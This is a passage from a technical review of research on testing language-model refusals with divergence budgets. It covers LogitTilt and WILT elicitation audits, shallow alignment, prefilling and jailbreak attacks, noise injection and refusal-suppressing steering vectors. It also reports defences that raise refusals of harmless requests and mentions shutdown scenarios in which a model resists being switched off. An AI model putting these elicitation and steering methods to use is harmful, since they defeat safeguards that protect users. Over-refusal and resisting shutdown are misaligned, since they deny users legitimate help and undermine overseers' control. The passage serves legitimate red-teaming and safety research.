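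WILT beat the baseline in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour. LogitTilt alone beat it in 25, tied in two where the chosen strength was zero, and lost in five, all on Gemma. The audits also changed the ranking of models. Under the baseline, Qwen looked more than 30 points safer than Llama on delusions, self-harm and medical advice. Under WILT, Qwen scored the same as Llama on delusions and self-harm, and worse on medical advice.

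Skapars and Manino say they kept the average token probability at or above the baseline's. Their full results show this for 26 of the 32 combinations. In the other six, five of them on Gemma, WILT's average was lower, by as much as 7.3 points.

### Would the model have written these transcripts itself?

Skapars and Manino argue that developers can learn more from an example of a failure than from its probability. Developers can read a transcript to find the cause, train the model against it, or use it to improve a monitor, while a rate of one in 10,000 gives them nothing to inspect. But this argument depends on the transcript being one the model would have produced on its own, and their main evidence for that is its average token probability.

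An average over tokens can hide the one token that makes a response rare. Suppose a model begins a harmful reply once in 5,000 responses because the first token has a probability of 0.0002, and each of the next 249 tokens has a probability of 0.55. The mean token probability is 54.8%, compared with 55% if the first token had been as likely as the rest. The geometric mean is more sensitive to small values, but it falls only to 53.3%. Both averages look normal even though the response almost never happens. The problem is worse in a three-turn conversation, because the original model scores each later reply given the earlier harmful ones.

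Sharper sampling can also raise the average token probability, even when the total divergence is large. If three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, ordinary sampling picks tokens with an average probability of 46%. If the instruction has no effect, so that b equals p, LogitTilt with β = 1 squares the probabilities and rescales them. The average rises to 53%, although the behaviour is no more favoured. The altered distribution is 0.09 nats from the original at each token, or 23 nats over 250 tokens.

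Skapars and Manino tested for this effect by cancelling the sharpening with a higher sampling temperature, which flattens the distribution. On Qwen's self-harm scenarios, the mean token probability fell to 51.6%, close to the 51.4% of ordinary sampling, while behaviour presence was still 97.6%. So sharpening explains nearly all of the rise in the mean but very little of the elicitation. The geometric mean stayed higher than under ordinary sampling, at 31.7% against 27.8%, perhaps partly because the floor removes the unlikely tokens that pull it down.

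Even the probability of a complete transcript doesn't show how rare the behaviour is. A response's probability is the geometric mean of its token probabilities raised to the power of its length in tokens. At 250 tokens, a response with LogitTilt's average of 37.1% has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁸, and one with the baseline's 27.5% has about 10⁻¹⁴⁰. The tilted response is more than 30 orders of magnitude more likely than an ordinary one, but there are so many more ordinary responses that a user will nearly always get one of those.

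A tester needs the combined probability of all responses that show the behaviour, and importance weights can estimate it. LogitTilt already computes the original and altered probabilities of every token, so recording the weights would add almost no computation. But with so much divergence, the estimate could need an impractical number of samples. It would also miss every harmful response that contains a token below the floor. If such tokens have a combined probability of 0.2% at each position, 39% of 250-token responses contain at least one.

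The most direct evidence comes from another experiment, in which Skapars and Manino tested six combinations of model and behaviour. They gave the unaltered model the same message as LogitTilt and sampled replies until the best one scored as high as a single LogitTilt reply, on average over 100 scenarios. This took a median of 48.5 samples. The fewest was 11 and the most was 898, for self-harm encouragement on Qwen.

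These counts aren't harm probabilities, because a few scenarios can require many more draws than the average suggests. Picking the best of 898 replies changes the output distribution by a divergence of at most 5.8 nats, and picking the best of 11 by at most 1.5. An adversary could therefore reach LogitTilt's average severity on a single reply with about 1/400 of the 2,300 nats that the floor allows.

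This supports the claim that the models can produce similarly harmful replies without steering, at rates that matter for a service with many users. It doesn't show that they would produce LogitTilt's particular transcripts. Ordinary sampling eventually found different replies, and LogitTilt gave these no higher a probability than it gave earlier, milder samples. An ideal tilt would have raised the probability of every high-scoring reply by the same factor.

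Skapars and Manino also scored each model's transcripts under the other three models, and the average token probabilities dropped sharply. For example, Llama's transcripts had a geometric mean token probability of 52.4% under Llama and 7.7% under Gemma. The transcripts therefore resemble the writing of the model that produced them, which helps a developer who wants to train on them. To decide which failure to fix first, the developer would still need to know how often each one happens.

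### Elicitation against plausibility

Skapars and Manino choose β separately for each model and behaviour, using 15 practice scenarios. They take the value that elicits the behaviour most while keeping the mean token probability within three points of the baseline's. After the run, they can also choose among the transcripts for each scenario, giving more weight either to the judge's score or to token probability. Plotting behaviour presence against mean token probability for different choices gives a trade-off curve.

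Raising β always increased behaviour presence, but its effect on token probability depended on the model and the behaviour. For self-harm encouragement on Qwen, a higher β sometimes increased token probability too. Sampling from the instructed distribution alone, with no floor, gave a presence of 99.0% but cut the mean token probability to 41.1%. Mixing in the original model therefore made the answers plausible again while still eliciting the behaviour.

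Steering the outputs gave a less favourable trade-off on Gemma than on Qwen. In the three behaviours for which Skapars and Manino compared every method, it led by 14 to 49 points on Qwen at equal token probability. It led by 12 to 36 points on Gemma, but mostly by letting token probability fall up to three points below the baseline's.

The curve's horizontal axis is wrong for a divergence test because sharpening can raise average token probability while moving the output distribution further from the original. A point on the curve therefore doesn't correspond to any particular divergence budget. Steering strength also differed between models, and Gemma's was weaker than the others' on most behaviours, which may partly explain its low scores.

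### When the instructed model refuses too

No method raised Gemma's score for self-harm encouragement above 50%. The baseline reached 34.6%, LogitTilt 47.4% and WILT 32.2%. Skapars and Manino suggest that Gemma sometimes refuses even when instructed to show the behaviour, which weakens the steering.

If the instructed model refuses, tilting towards it makes refusal more likely. In the example with four first words, suppose the instructed model gives "Sorry" a probability of 95%, "That" and "Sure" 2% each, and "Yes" 1%. At β = 1, the probability of "Sorry" rises from 90% to 99.8%. A low score could then mean that the model's refusals are robust, or just that the test made refusal more likely. Gemma's refusals under direct instruction are some evidence of robustness against prompts, but little evidence of robustness against other perturbations of the same size. WILT still found several Gemma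 transcripts with the maximum score for every behaviour.

The choice of steering distribution also mattered a great deal on Qwen. Behaviour presence was 99.5% with the instructed model, 68.1% with an instructed smaller model from the same family, 58.8% with a version of Qwen whose refusal direction had been removed, and 22.0% with the difference between two small models. The target was the same each time, so a tester who had tried only the last method would have thought the target much safer.

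### Few of the behaviours test refusal

A refusal test needs a harmful request that the model should decline. Bloom's scenarios mostly avoid such requests because they test whether the model misbehaves without being told to. The judge gives a lower score if the user directly asks for the behaviour. The scoring instructions for self-harm encouragement describe that case as closer to a failure of compliance than to the tendency being measured.

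The scenario closest to a refusal test is in the racial bias behaviour, where a theatre student asks for a monologue by a segregationist politician and the model could decline or write it with care. Four other behaviours mainly test safe completion. A distressed user needs support, someone with symptoms of a blood clot needs to be sent to emergency care, a deluded user needs gentle correction, and an executive in a negotiation needs honest advice. A flat refusal would often be a poor answer to these users. The political bias behaviour tests even-handedness, and the goblin behaviour does not test safety. In the shutdown scenarios, the model can fail by refusing an instruction to let itself be switched off.

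So the rise from 51.0% to 99.5% is evidence about how robust Qwen's supportive replies are. It may not generalize to requests for dangerous instructions, which models usually answer with a stock refusal.

Pernice and Aranguri applied a similar mixture to plain harmful requests to estimate how often a model complies. They mixed Qwen 3 4B with a version whose refusal direction had been removed, using weights that sum to one and so avoid LogitTilt's automatic sharpening. They measured compliance at mixtures where it was common. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly linearly as the original model's share increased, so they extended the line to estimate the rate for the original model alone.

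The test used HarmBench requests that Qwen had refused in all 100 attempts. The task was to predict which ones it would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. The extrapolation matched the accuracy of ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses. It also beat importance sampling, although that baseline sampled directly from the altered model, without tuning a proposal to stay close to the original. The test measures whether the method ranks requests correctly, which is easier than estimating the probability of a harmful answer to each one.

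The reader who suggested capping the ratios also pointed out how the extrapolation could fail. Suppose the original model calls a user a buffoon once in 100,000 responses and a numbskull once in a million, while the altered version nearly always says "numbskull". Mixing in the altered version makes only "numbskull" more common, so the extrapolation gives an insult rate of one in a million when the true rate is 11 in a million.

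## Where in a response aligned and unaligned models differ

A per-token divergence limit is the same at every position in a response, but safety training changes a model's next-token probabilities much more in the first few tokens than in later ones. Researchers call this pattern shallow alignment. A tester with a small divergence budget will therefore usually get the most from it by using it on those first tokens.

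### Divergence along a harmful answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, introduced the term and a way of measuring the pattern. They compared base models with aligned versions of the same models, which developers have further trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. The pairs came from the Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B families. For each of 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark, a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues gave both versions of a model the same answer, one token at a time, and at each position k calculated

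KL( P_aligned(· | x, y₁ … y_{k−1}) ‖ P_base(· | x, y₁ … y_{k−1}) )

Here y₁ to y_{k−1} are the tokens of the harmful answer so far. In both families, the average divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

They conclude that most of safety training's KL "budget" goes to the opening. "Budget" is a metaphor, since nobody set a limit and the divergence was measured after training. "Most" is also doubtful, because the divergence is higher per token at the start, but small divergences at hundreds of later positions add up. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar curve for Llama-3.1-8B, which starts at about 1.8, presumably in nats, and falls to about 0.5. If the high value lasted for ten tokens and the low value for the next 90, the opening would contribute 18 nats and the rest 45.

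Adding up such a curve also does not give the sequence-level divergence, because the chain rule requires the earlier tokens to come from the aligned model, which would seldom write these harmful answers. A low value at token 20 means that, given the first 19 tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned model's prediction for the next token is close to the base model's.

### How much the opening decides

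Stronger evidence for shallow alignment comes from changing how a response begins. Qi and colleagues started each model's response with one of five stock refusal openings and let the model write the rest. They then used GPT-4 to judge whether each response was harmful.

| Model | Harmful responses, model's own opening | Harmful responses, refusal opening supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 68.6% | 2.1% to 16.4% |
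| Llama-2-7B, aligned | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B, base | 85.4% | 1.0% to 14.1% |
| Gemma-7B, aligned | 2.1% | 0% |

A base model with no safety training was almost as safe as its aligned version when its response started with the most effective opening. The aligned models nearly always produce such an opening on their own. On the same benchmark, Llama began 96.1% of its responses with one of two stock phrases, and Gemma began 96.7% with a single phrase.

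Conversely, when Qi and colleagues supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the aligned models' rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied part got longer.

They found the same concentration when they trained the aligned Llama model on harmful examples. Six training steps raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9% and changed the early tokens far more than the later ones. Here they measured the retrained model's divergence from the aligned one along responses that the retrained model generated, so the per-token values do add up to the sequence-level KL(Q‖P) that a divergence budget limits. If the two rates are taken as harm probabilities, the total must average at least 3.3 nats per response.

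### Spending one nat in two ways

Suppose a model writes 100-token responses and has a harm probability of 0.0001. A tester with 1 nat of divergence can put it all on the first token or put 0.01 nats on each token. As with a per-token cap, the result depends on where the response can turn harmful. For simplicity, assume that a response stays harmful once it turns harmful.

| Where the response can turn harmful | Harm probability, 1 nat on the first token | Harm probability, 0.01 nats on every token |
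|---|---|---|
| Only at the first token | 15.5% | 0.38% |
| At any of the 100 tokens, with equal chance | 9.5% | 14.6% |

In the first row, concentrating all the divergence at the opening reaches the worst case for 1 nat, while spreading it evenly puts 99% of it on tokens that make no difference. In the second row, the even spread is slightly more effective. A model with shallow alignment is closer to the first row. A tester who applies a small, uniform perturbation to such a model could conclude that its refusals are robust, even though the same total divergence would break many of them if concentrated on one token.

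Deeper alignment is a strong defence against perturbations confined to the opening of a response, but a much weaker one against an adversary who can also act later. Suppose further training gives the first model in the example three later points, at each of which a harmful answer turns back into a refusal nine times out of ten. Its harm probability falls to one in ten million. With 1 nat, a tester who can change only the first token now raises that probability to about 0.016%, down from 15.5% before the extra training. An ideal adversary who can use the nat anywhere in the response still raises it to 7.9%.

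### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues suggest that training rarely includes responses that start to comply with a harmful request and then refuse. People who write example refusals usually refuse from the start. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, and once these all begin with a refusal, the model is almost never trained to stop a harmful answer midway.

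*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the pattern would arise even when the training data contain complete refusals, because most of a refusal is easy to predict from its opening. The paper uses the term "autoregressive consistency" for a model's tendency to continue a response the way it began. Formally, it assumes that for every refusal and every harmful answer in the training data, and for any small number ε, there is a position after which the base model always gives the response's next token a probability above 1 − ε.

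Training changes a model's weights in proportion to a gradient, which measures how much a small change in the weights would improve the result. In ordinary supervised training, the gradient with respect to the correct token's score is one minus that token's probability. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 2%, this gradient is 0.98. If it gives the twentieth word 95%, the gradient is only 0.05. Training therefore mostly teaches the model to start refusing, because the base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun.

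Lyu and colleagues state in Proposition 2.1 that, beyond the position in the assumption, the gradient of the next-token probabilities is smaller than C√(2ε). C is a cap on how strongly the weights can affect the scores the model turns into probabilities. The result applies at the start of training, when the model still has the base model's weights. They then derive small gradients late in the response for supervised fine-tuning and for direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses.

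The assumption is much stronger than their measurements support. They measured next-token probabilities in refusals and harmful answers to 256 instructions, using Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The average probability rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5, which they describe as a "soft" version of the assumption. With ε at 0.5, the proposition's bound is C, which adds nothing because the softmax already keeps the gradient below C/2. The bound is informative only when the next token has a probability above 87.5%. An average of 0.5 may still include many such tokens, so the mechanism could be real even though the theorem doesn't apply to whole responses.

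Bach and colleagues attribute the pattern to position itself. They argue that gradients weaken later in a response because later tokens depend on longer contexts, while early tokens influence everything that follows. A late token that the base model doesn't expect should therefore produce a small gradient under their explanation, but a large one under Lyu and colleagues'.

Some evidence favours predictability over position as the explanation. Qi and colleagues trained a model on responses that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal, so that the refusal comes late and is unexpected. This increased the divergence from the base model at later positions, and often made the model more robust to common attacks. Training can evidently change a model's predictions at late positions when the text there is unexpected, although position may still weaken the effect.

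### Three attempts to move the divergence

Later papers have tried to control where the divergence occurs. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) spreads it across the reasoning and the final answer of models that reason in writing before they reply. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu et al., 2026) leaves it near the start but tries to attach it to an explicit decision. *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon et al., 2025) keeps it high throughout generation in diffusion language models, which fill in a response's tokens in any order instead of from left to right.

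| Method and model | Divergence on harmful requests | Test | Safe before | Safe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, distilled DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | High throughout | Jailbreak prompts | 53.2% | 98.4% |
| Ma and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Peaks, then fades | Multi-turn attacks | 59.9% | 90.4% |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Peaks, then fades | Multi-turn attacks | 46.1% | 93.4% |
| Jeung and colleagues, LLaDA-1.5 | High throughout | Plain requests and four attacks | 41.6% | 90.9% |

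The tests and judges differ between rows, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. But safety rose above 90% in every row, whether the divergence lasted or faded.

Sun and colleagues train a model with four rewards, which are for recognising risk as it reasons, keeping harmful content out of both the reasoning and the answer, making the two agree, and giving a useful reply. On safety data, the trained model's divergence from the base model is high throughout the response. On general data it is low, which suggests that the change is specific to harmful requests. In a separate test with three automated jailbreak methods, the model resisted 96% to 98% of attacks, compared with 84% to 92% for STAR-1, an earlier defence.

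However, none of these tests supplies the beginning of a response, where lasting divergence should help most. The closest is GCG, an attack that usually searches for text that makes a compliant opening likely. The model resisted it 96% of the time. The training also teaches a set pattern of assessing the request, justifying a refusal and suggesting an alternative, so some of the divergence may come from the new format. Refusals of harmless requests also rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. A version that Sun and colleagues also trained to answer harmless requests refused 22.3% of them, but its safety on the jailbreak prompts was slightly lower, at 95.6%.

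Ma and colleagues have the model write one line about the user's intent and another with its decision to comply or refuse before it replies. In the version shown in the table, reinforcement learning rewards the model when its decision matches the known nature of the conversation. They compare the trained model with the same model without this training, given only the instructions for the format. The divergence between the two rises before the decision, peaks near it and then fades.

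The location of that peak is less certain than it seems. Ma and colleagues measured divergence along a reply from the base model, which had neither the training nor the instructions, so the reply should contain no decision line. They took the position of the decision from other replies, in which the model used the new format. The curve therefore shows that the two models disagree most near where a decision would usually come.

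Ma and colleagues provide more convincing evidence by intervening directly. In 104 attack conversations, they replaced the model's decision with their own. When the imposed decision was to refuse, even the untrained models gave only safe replies. When it was to comply, the untrained models became much less safe, while the trained models stayed far safer. The decision does control the reply, but training also changed what the models write after it. Training also increased refusals of harmless requests on the XSTest benchmark, from 10.0% to 20.4% on Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% on Qwen.

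Before adding their defence, Jeung and colleagues measured the divergence between base and aligned models in the LLaDA family on 150 harmful prompts. It was high in the first few steps and then fell quickly, whether the models filled in tokens from left to right, in order of confidence or at random. The fall therefore depends on how much of the response has been filled in, not on where the next token goes. An explanation based on position does not fit this result well, because diffusion models learn by restoring randomly hidden tokens. Lyu and colleagues' idea fits better, although they prove their results only for models that write from left to right.

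Jeung and colleagues then hid random tokens in harmful answers and trained the models to fill each gap with the token that marks the end of a text. After this training, LLaDA-1.5's divergence from the base model stayed high to the end of the response in all three orders. The next table gives attack success rates before and after the training. PAIR and ReNeLLM rewrite the request, while the last two attacks supply part of a harmful response.

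| Model | PAIR | ReNeLLM | Beginning supplied | Response with gaps supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 77.5% → 12.3% | 56.5% → 16.7% | 69.6% → 1.9% | 82.9% → 1.3% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 70.6% → 11.3% | 58.3% → 22.1% | 67.7% → 3.8% | 82.7% → 3.5% |
| Dream | 11.0% → 3.8% | 41.5% → 9.4% | 64.0% → 0.0% | 84.4% → 0.0% |

The defence stopped nearly all attacks that supply part of a response, but fewer of those that rewrite the request. One would expect this if the lasting divergence reflects an ability to stop partway through a harmful answer. A rewritten request can also hide that the answer is harmful, and then nothing prompts the model to stop.

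These results aren't explained by a general tendency to refuse, which would also produce high divergence on harmful prompts. The trained models answered every harmless request in XSTest. On 70 long requests that look harmful but aren't, LLaDA's compliance fell from 55.7% to 47.1%, while LLaDA-1.5's rose from 45.7% to 54.3%.

The high divergence comes largely from one token. If a base model gives the end marker a probability of 0.1% at some position and the trained model gives it 90%, the divergence there is about 5.9 nats, provided the other tokens keep their relative probabilities. Any other token with the same two probabilities would give the same figure. When Jeung and colleagues used the word "the" instead of the end marker, PAIR's success rate was 15.0% instead of 12.5%. The score on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, changed more, falling from 63.2 to 55.7. The models become safer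 because training moves probability away from harmful words, and which harmless token receives it matters little for safety.

### Raising late divergence directly

In all three cases, training changed the models' behaviour and their divergence together. Bach and colleagues come closer to testing divergence by itself, because they raise it during generation, without changing any weights. At each token, they find the words that have a higher probability under the base model than under the aligned model, and lower those words' scores in proportion to the gap. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the divergence from the base model from about 1.8 to 10.0 at early positions and from 0.5 to 6.0 at late ones. When they supplied the first four tokens of a harmful response, the attack success rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%.

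The high curve is expected, because penalizing whatever the base model prefers pushes the output away from that model. The fall in attack success is a real finding, but it has several possible causes. The intervention exaggerates a difference that safety training had already created, so its direction may matter more than its size. It also raises divergence at both early and late positions. Finally, a divergence of 6 to 10 nats at every token is very large. At 10 nats, the tokens the altered model picks are typically about 22,000 times as likely as they are under the base model.

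Such a large change could make harmful answers incoherent, and a judge might then score them as safe. Scores on most standard benchmarks changed by no more than one or two points, which shows that the model still worked on ordinary questions. But those benchmarks mostly use short or multiple-choice answers, so they are weak evidence about long replies to harmful requests. A useful control would raise late divergence by the same amount in an arbitrary direction. If attacks still worked on that model, the protection would come from the direction of the change rather than its size.

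### Deep divergence without much protection

Ma and colleagues' results include something close to that control. A model given instructions for their format but no extra training also diverged from the base model at the first token and throughout the response. On Llama, the instructions raised average safety from 59.9% to 60.5% in one version and 66.3% in another. On Qwen, they raised it from 46.1% to about 71%, well short of the trained model's 93.4%. Lasting divergence can therefore come with a large improvement in safety or almost none.

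One reason is that KL divergence counts changes in style as readily as changes in substance. Suppose a base model is equally likely to use either of two list markers, and the aligned version uses one of them 99% of the time. The divergence at that token is 0.64 nats, more than the average of 0.5 that Bach and colleagues measured for Llama late in the response. They found that the words the base model favours more than the aligned one are mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. The number of such words fell along the response for both harmful instructions (from about 45 to 35) and harmless ones (from about 30 to 25). At least part of the usual curve is therefore unrelated to refusing.

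The reverse inference, from small divergence to similar behaviour, is safer but still imperfect. If an aligned model's predictions late in a harmful answer were almost identical to the base model's, it would continue the answer much as the base model does. But at 0.5 nats per token, the predictions are far from identical. The divergence adds up to 50 nats over 100 tokens, which is enough to allow completely different behaviour.

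A tester can learn more by supplying part of a harmful answer and measuring how often the model recovers. Ma and colleagues did this after forcing a decision to refuse. The untrained models lost most of their safety after a handful of harmful tokens. The trained Llama model lost it gradually, while the trained Qwen model was only slightly better than its untrained version when the supplied part was longer. Yet Qwen had the higher average safety in the multi-turn tests, 93.4% against 90.4%, so a model can resist prompt-based attacks and still be unable to recover once it has started a harmful answer.

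The usual curves also measure divergence in the wrong direction for estimating how far a tester must move the aligned model to undo its safety training. They give KL(aligned‖base), but the divergence of that move is KL(base‖aligned). Suppose the aligned model opens with a refusal 99.9% of the time and the base model does so 20% of the time. If we count only whether the response opens with a refusal, the published direction gives 1.6 nats and the direction the tester needs gives 5.0. A tester who set the budget at 1.6 nats, because training had moved the model that far, could not fully restore the base model's behaviour.

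## Noise and steering inside the network

A tester with access to a network's internal values can perturb them directly by adding random noise or a steering vector. Limiting the size of the addition does not set a divergence budget, because many calculations follow before the network produces token probabilities. An addition of a given size may change the output distribution drastically or hardly at all, depending on its direction.

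### From internal change to output change

Let p be the next-token distribution and u a small change to the internal values at one layer. The KL divergence caused by u is zero when u is zero and can never be negative, so its slope there must be zero. For small changes the main term is therefore quadratic:

KL ≈ ½ uᵀFu, with F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the token probabilities respond to each internal direction. J, the Jacobian, lists how fast each token's score changes with each internal value, before the model turns the scores into probabilities. The expression is half the variance of the score changes, with tokens weighted by their original probabilities. KL(Q‖P) and KL(P‖Q) have the same main term, so a tester can use either for very small changes.

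Suppose a model's response starts with "Sorry" with probability 0.50, "I" with 0.49 and "Sure" with 0.01. "Sorry" and "I" always lead to a refusal, and "Sure" always leads to compliance. A change of size u along a wording direction adds u to the score of "Sorry", and a change of the same size along a compliance direction adds u to the score of "Sure".

| Direction and size of change | ½uᵀFu, nats | Exact KL(Q‖P), nats | Probability of compliance |
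|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, 0.2 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.90% |
| Compliance, 0.2 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 1.22% |
| Wording, 5 | 3.13 | 0.65 | 0.01% |
| Compliance, 5 | 0.12 | 2.09 | 60.0% |

At size 0.2, the wording change has more than 20 times the divergence of the compliance change, but only the compliance change makes a harmful answer more likely. Because the two changes are the same size inside the network, a limit on internal size would allow both or neither.

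At size 5, the approximation puts the two directions in the wrong order. It gives 0.12 nats for a change that actually produces 2.09 nats and makes the model comply 60% of the time. The variance is calculated from the original probabilities, in which "Sure" is very rare, so the approximation doesn't reflect how common "Sure" has become. For rare harmful answers, a tester should calculate the KL divergence from the altered probabilities themselves, which takes only one more run of the network.

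### Adding noise to every layer

Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added zero-mean Gaussian noise to the internal values of open chat models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, including versions of Gemma, Llama 3, Qwen and Yi. The noise had the same spread at every layer, and they drew new noise for each run of the network. They gave the models harmful instructions and used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, to label the responses. In most models, noise raised the rate of unsafe responses, by up to 27% (presumably percentage points).

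Each model was tested with its own range of noise levels, chosen to change the score significantly while leaving the text readable. The reported significance (p < 0.001, from 12 trials) is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because a significant change was a condition for choosing the level. The models also can't be ranked fairly, because their noise levels differed and the same amount of noise disturbs a network more if its internal values are small. The experiment limited the size of the noise and required readable text, but it did not bound output divergence.

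For small noise with standard deviation σ, the average divergence at one layer is about ½σ² times the sum of F's diagonal entries. In the three-token example, the wording direction accounts for 96% of that sum. Noise can therefore reach a divergence limit mostly through changes unrelated to refusal.

Some rise in harmful answers is also expected from noise in any model that nearly always refuses. If the probability of compliance starts at 1% and noise is equally likely to raise or lower the score of "Sure" by 2, the probability becomes either 6.9% or 0.14%. The average is 3.5%, because a probability of 1% can rise much further than it can fall. The same noise should make a model refuse more of the harmless requests it nearly always answers. Comparing the two effects would show whether refusals are more fragile than other behaviour.

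Qwen2.5 was an exception, going straight from coherent refusals to gibberish or empty output as the noise increased. Shahani and Scheutz suggest that its additional reinforcement learning may explain this, since the earlier Qwen2 did become less safe under noise, but the two generations may differ in many other ways. Size didn't predict robustness. The 7-billion-parameter Gemma was less robust than the 2-billion one, while the 27-billion Gemma-2 did much better.

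The paper's abstract says that deeper safety fine-tuning gave no extra protection, but the experiment behind this claim didn't vary safety training. Shahani and Scheutz trained versions of Gemma 2B on school maths problems, varying the number of training passes and unique examples, and measured their maths accuracy under noise. The better-trained versions lost their advantage as the noise increased. Deeper safety training may lose its effect on refusals in the same way, but the experiment doesn't test this.

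The paper also reports that noise left reasoning largely intact. On 15 competition maths problems, a distilled DeepSeek model averaged about four correct answers both without noise and at the lower noise levels, but fewer than two at the higher levels. This model gave unsafe answers to 71% of the harmful instructions without noise, so its results can't show whether noise damages refusals before it damages reasoning.

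### Steering for harmless purposes

Developers sometimes add steering vectors to make a model more useful. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two such vectors on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. One was meant to stop the models from refusing harmless requests, and the other to make them answer in JSON, a structured data format. Both had the intended effect. Gemma's refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and its share of valid JSON responses rose from 69% to 81%.

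Both vectors also made every model less safe. On 400 plain requests from HarmBench, the compliance vector raised Llama-3's rate of harmful responses from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised Llama-2's from 0% to 11.5%. The compliance result isn't very surprising, because that vector is designed to suppress refusals and is applied to every request. The JSON result is more worrying, because that vector's purpose has nothing to do with refusals.

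Steering also made automated jailbreaks more successful against Llama-2:

| Attack | Requests | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP, which combines persuasion strategies | 400 | 77% | 95% | 88.75% |
| PAIR, which rewrites the prompt | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| TAP, which searches a tree of rewrites | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |

Most of the evidence comes from the CoP test. The JSON vector's effect under PAIR amounts to two more successes in 50.

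Xiong and colleagues then measured the KL divergence between the original and steered versions of Llama-3 and Gemma at each token. They used 125 harmful responses that Mistral-7B had written to HarmBench requests, along with responses to harmless requests. The divergence was highest in the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests, and then quickly levelled off. Safety training also usually changes the opening of a response most, and they conclude that steering weakens refusals by making a compliant opening more likely.

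Their explanation is plausible, but the curves alone can't establish it. A model steered towards JSON will often begin with a bracket, which produces a high divergence at the first token even if a refusal follows inside the JSON. The curves also measure divergence on harmful answers written by another model, so they don't give the divergence of the steered model's own responses. The change in behaviour does set a minimum for that divergence. If the rates for plain requests are harm probabilities, the compliance vector must have moved Llama-3's output distribution by at least 0.85 nats per response on average.

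### Similar divergence, different refusal rates

In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) test more directly whether divergence predicts refusal. They measure how sharply a behavioural loss curves as the steering vector changes. The loss is the negative log-probability of a chosen first token, such as "I" for refusals. One part of its matrix of second derivatives is the Fisher matrix F, averaged over prompts and multiplied by the square of the steering strength. The other part comes from the curvature of the network itself.

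Azizi and colleagues say that the Fisher part usually dominates. When it does, the directions of highest curvature, which they call sharp, are roughly those in which output divergence rises fastest. Across three models and four behaviours, the largest curvature they found was 50 to 3,727 times the smallest.

They then split ordinary steering vectors into a sharp part and the rest. The sharp part was typically 1% to 5% of a vector's squared length, so removing it shortened the vector by less than 3%. Yet on Llama-3.1-8B, where the full vectors produced a KL divergence from the unsteered model of about 19 nats per token, removing the sharp part cut that divergence to between a quarter and a third.

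To test the effect on refusals, they used vectors intended to weaken them. A language model judged whether each response complied, partly complied or refused:

| | Refusals, Qwen2.5-7B (50 requests) | Refusals, Llama-3.1-8B (100 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 94% | 92% |
| Whole vector | 24% | 67% |
| Vector without its sharp part | 20% | 60% |
| Sharp part alone, scaled to full length | 58% | 100% |

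Removing the sharp part did not weaken the vector's effect on refusals. The effect may have become slightly stronger, but differences of two responses in 50 and seven in 100 are too small to show this. The figures for the whole vector on Qwen also add up to only 92%, so its true refusal rate could be as high as 32%.

Steering with the sharp part produced only refusals on Llama, many of which repeated one phrase over and over. On Qwen it cut refusals from 94% to 58%, but only 2% of responses fully complied and the other 40% were mostly incoherent. In a separate test, it made both models refuse at least 95% of 100 harmless requests. This suggests that it disrupts the models generally and doesn't make them better at recognising harm.

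The clearest mismatch between divergence and refusal was on Llama, where the whole vector and the sharp part had nearly identical divergence curves, at about 19 nats per token, but refusal rates of 67% and 100%. A tester who saw only the divergence would have no reason to expect different behaviour. Azizi and colleagues don't state which prompts they used for the curves, so the divergence and refusal figures may come from different requests.

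They also conclude from these curves that the sharp part accounts for essentially all of the whole vector's divergence. But they had scaled the sharp part up to the whole vector's length before measuring. It originally made up 2.6% of the vector's squared length, so it was about a sixth as long. Removing it lowered the divergence, which is better evidence that it matters.

All these divergences are very large. At 19 nats per token, a 100-token response has a divergence of about 1,900 nats, or around 500 to 600 without the sharp part. A fall in refusals from 92% to 67% requires only about 0.26 nats, so almost all of the divergence must come from other changes, such as wording and incoherence. The experiment shows that a large divergence can be a poor guide to refusal, but it doesn't test the small divergence budgets that a careful tester would set.

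The sharp part does sometimes affect refusal. In another experiment, Azizi and colleagues used vectors intended to strengthen refusals. On Qwen, these instead reduced refusals from 78% to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer. Removing the sharp part raised refusals to between 88% and 98%. A change of a few percent in the vector's length reversed its effect, so a limit on internal distance can also miss a large change in behaviour.

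### Measuring divergence only on refusal words

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, narrow the measurement to a small set of tokens, R, that often appear in refusals. Their refusal-token divergence is

D_R(p‖q) = Σ p(s) ln[p(s)/q(s)], summed over the tokens s in R

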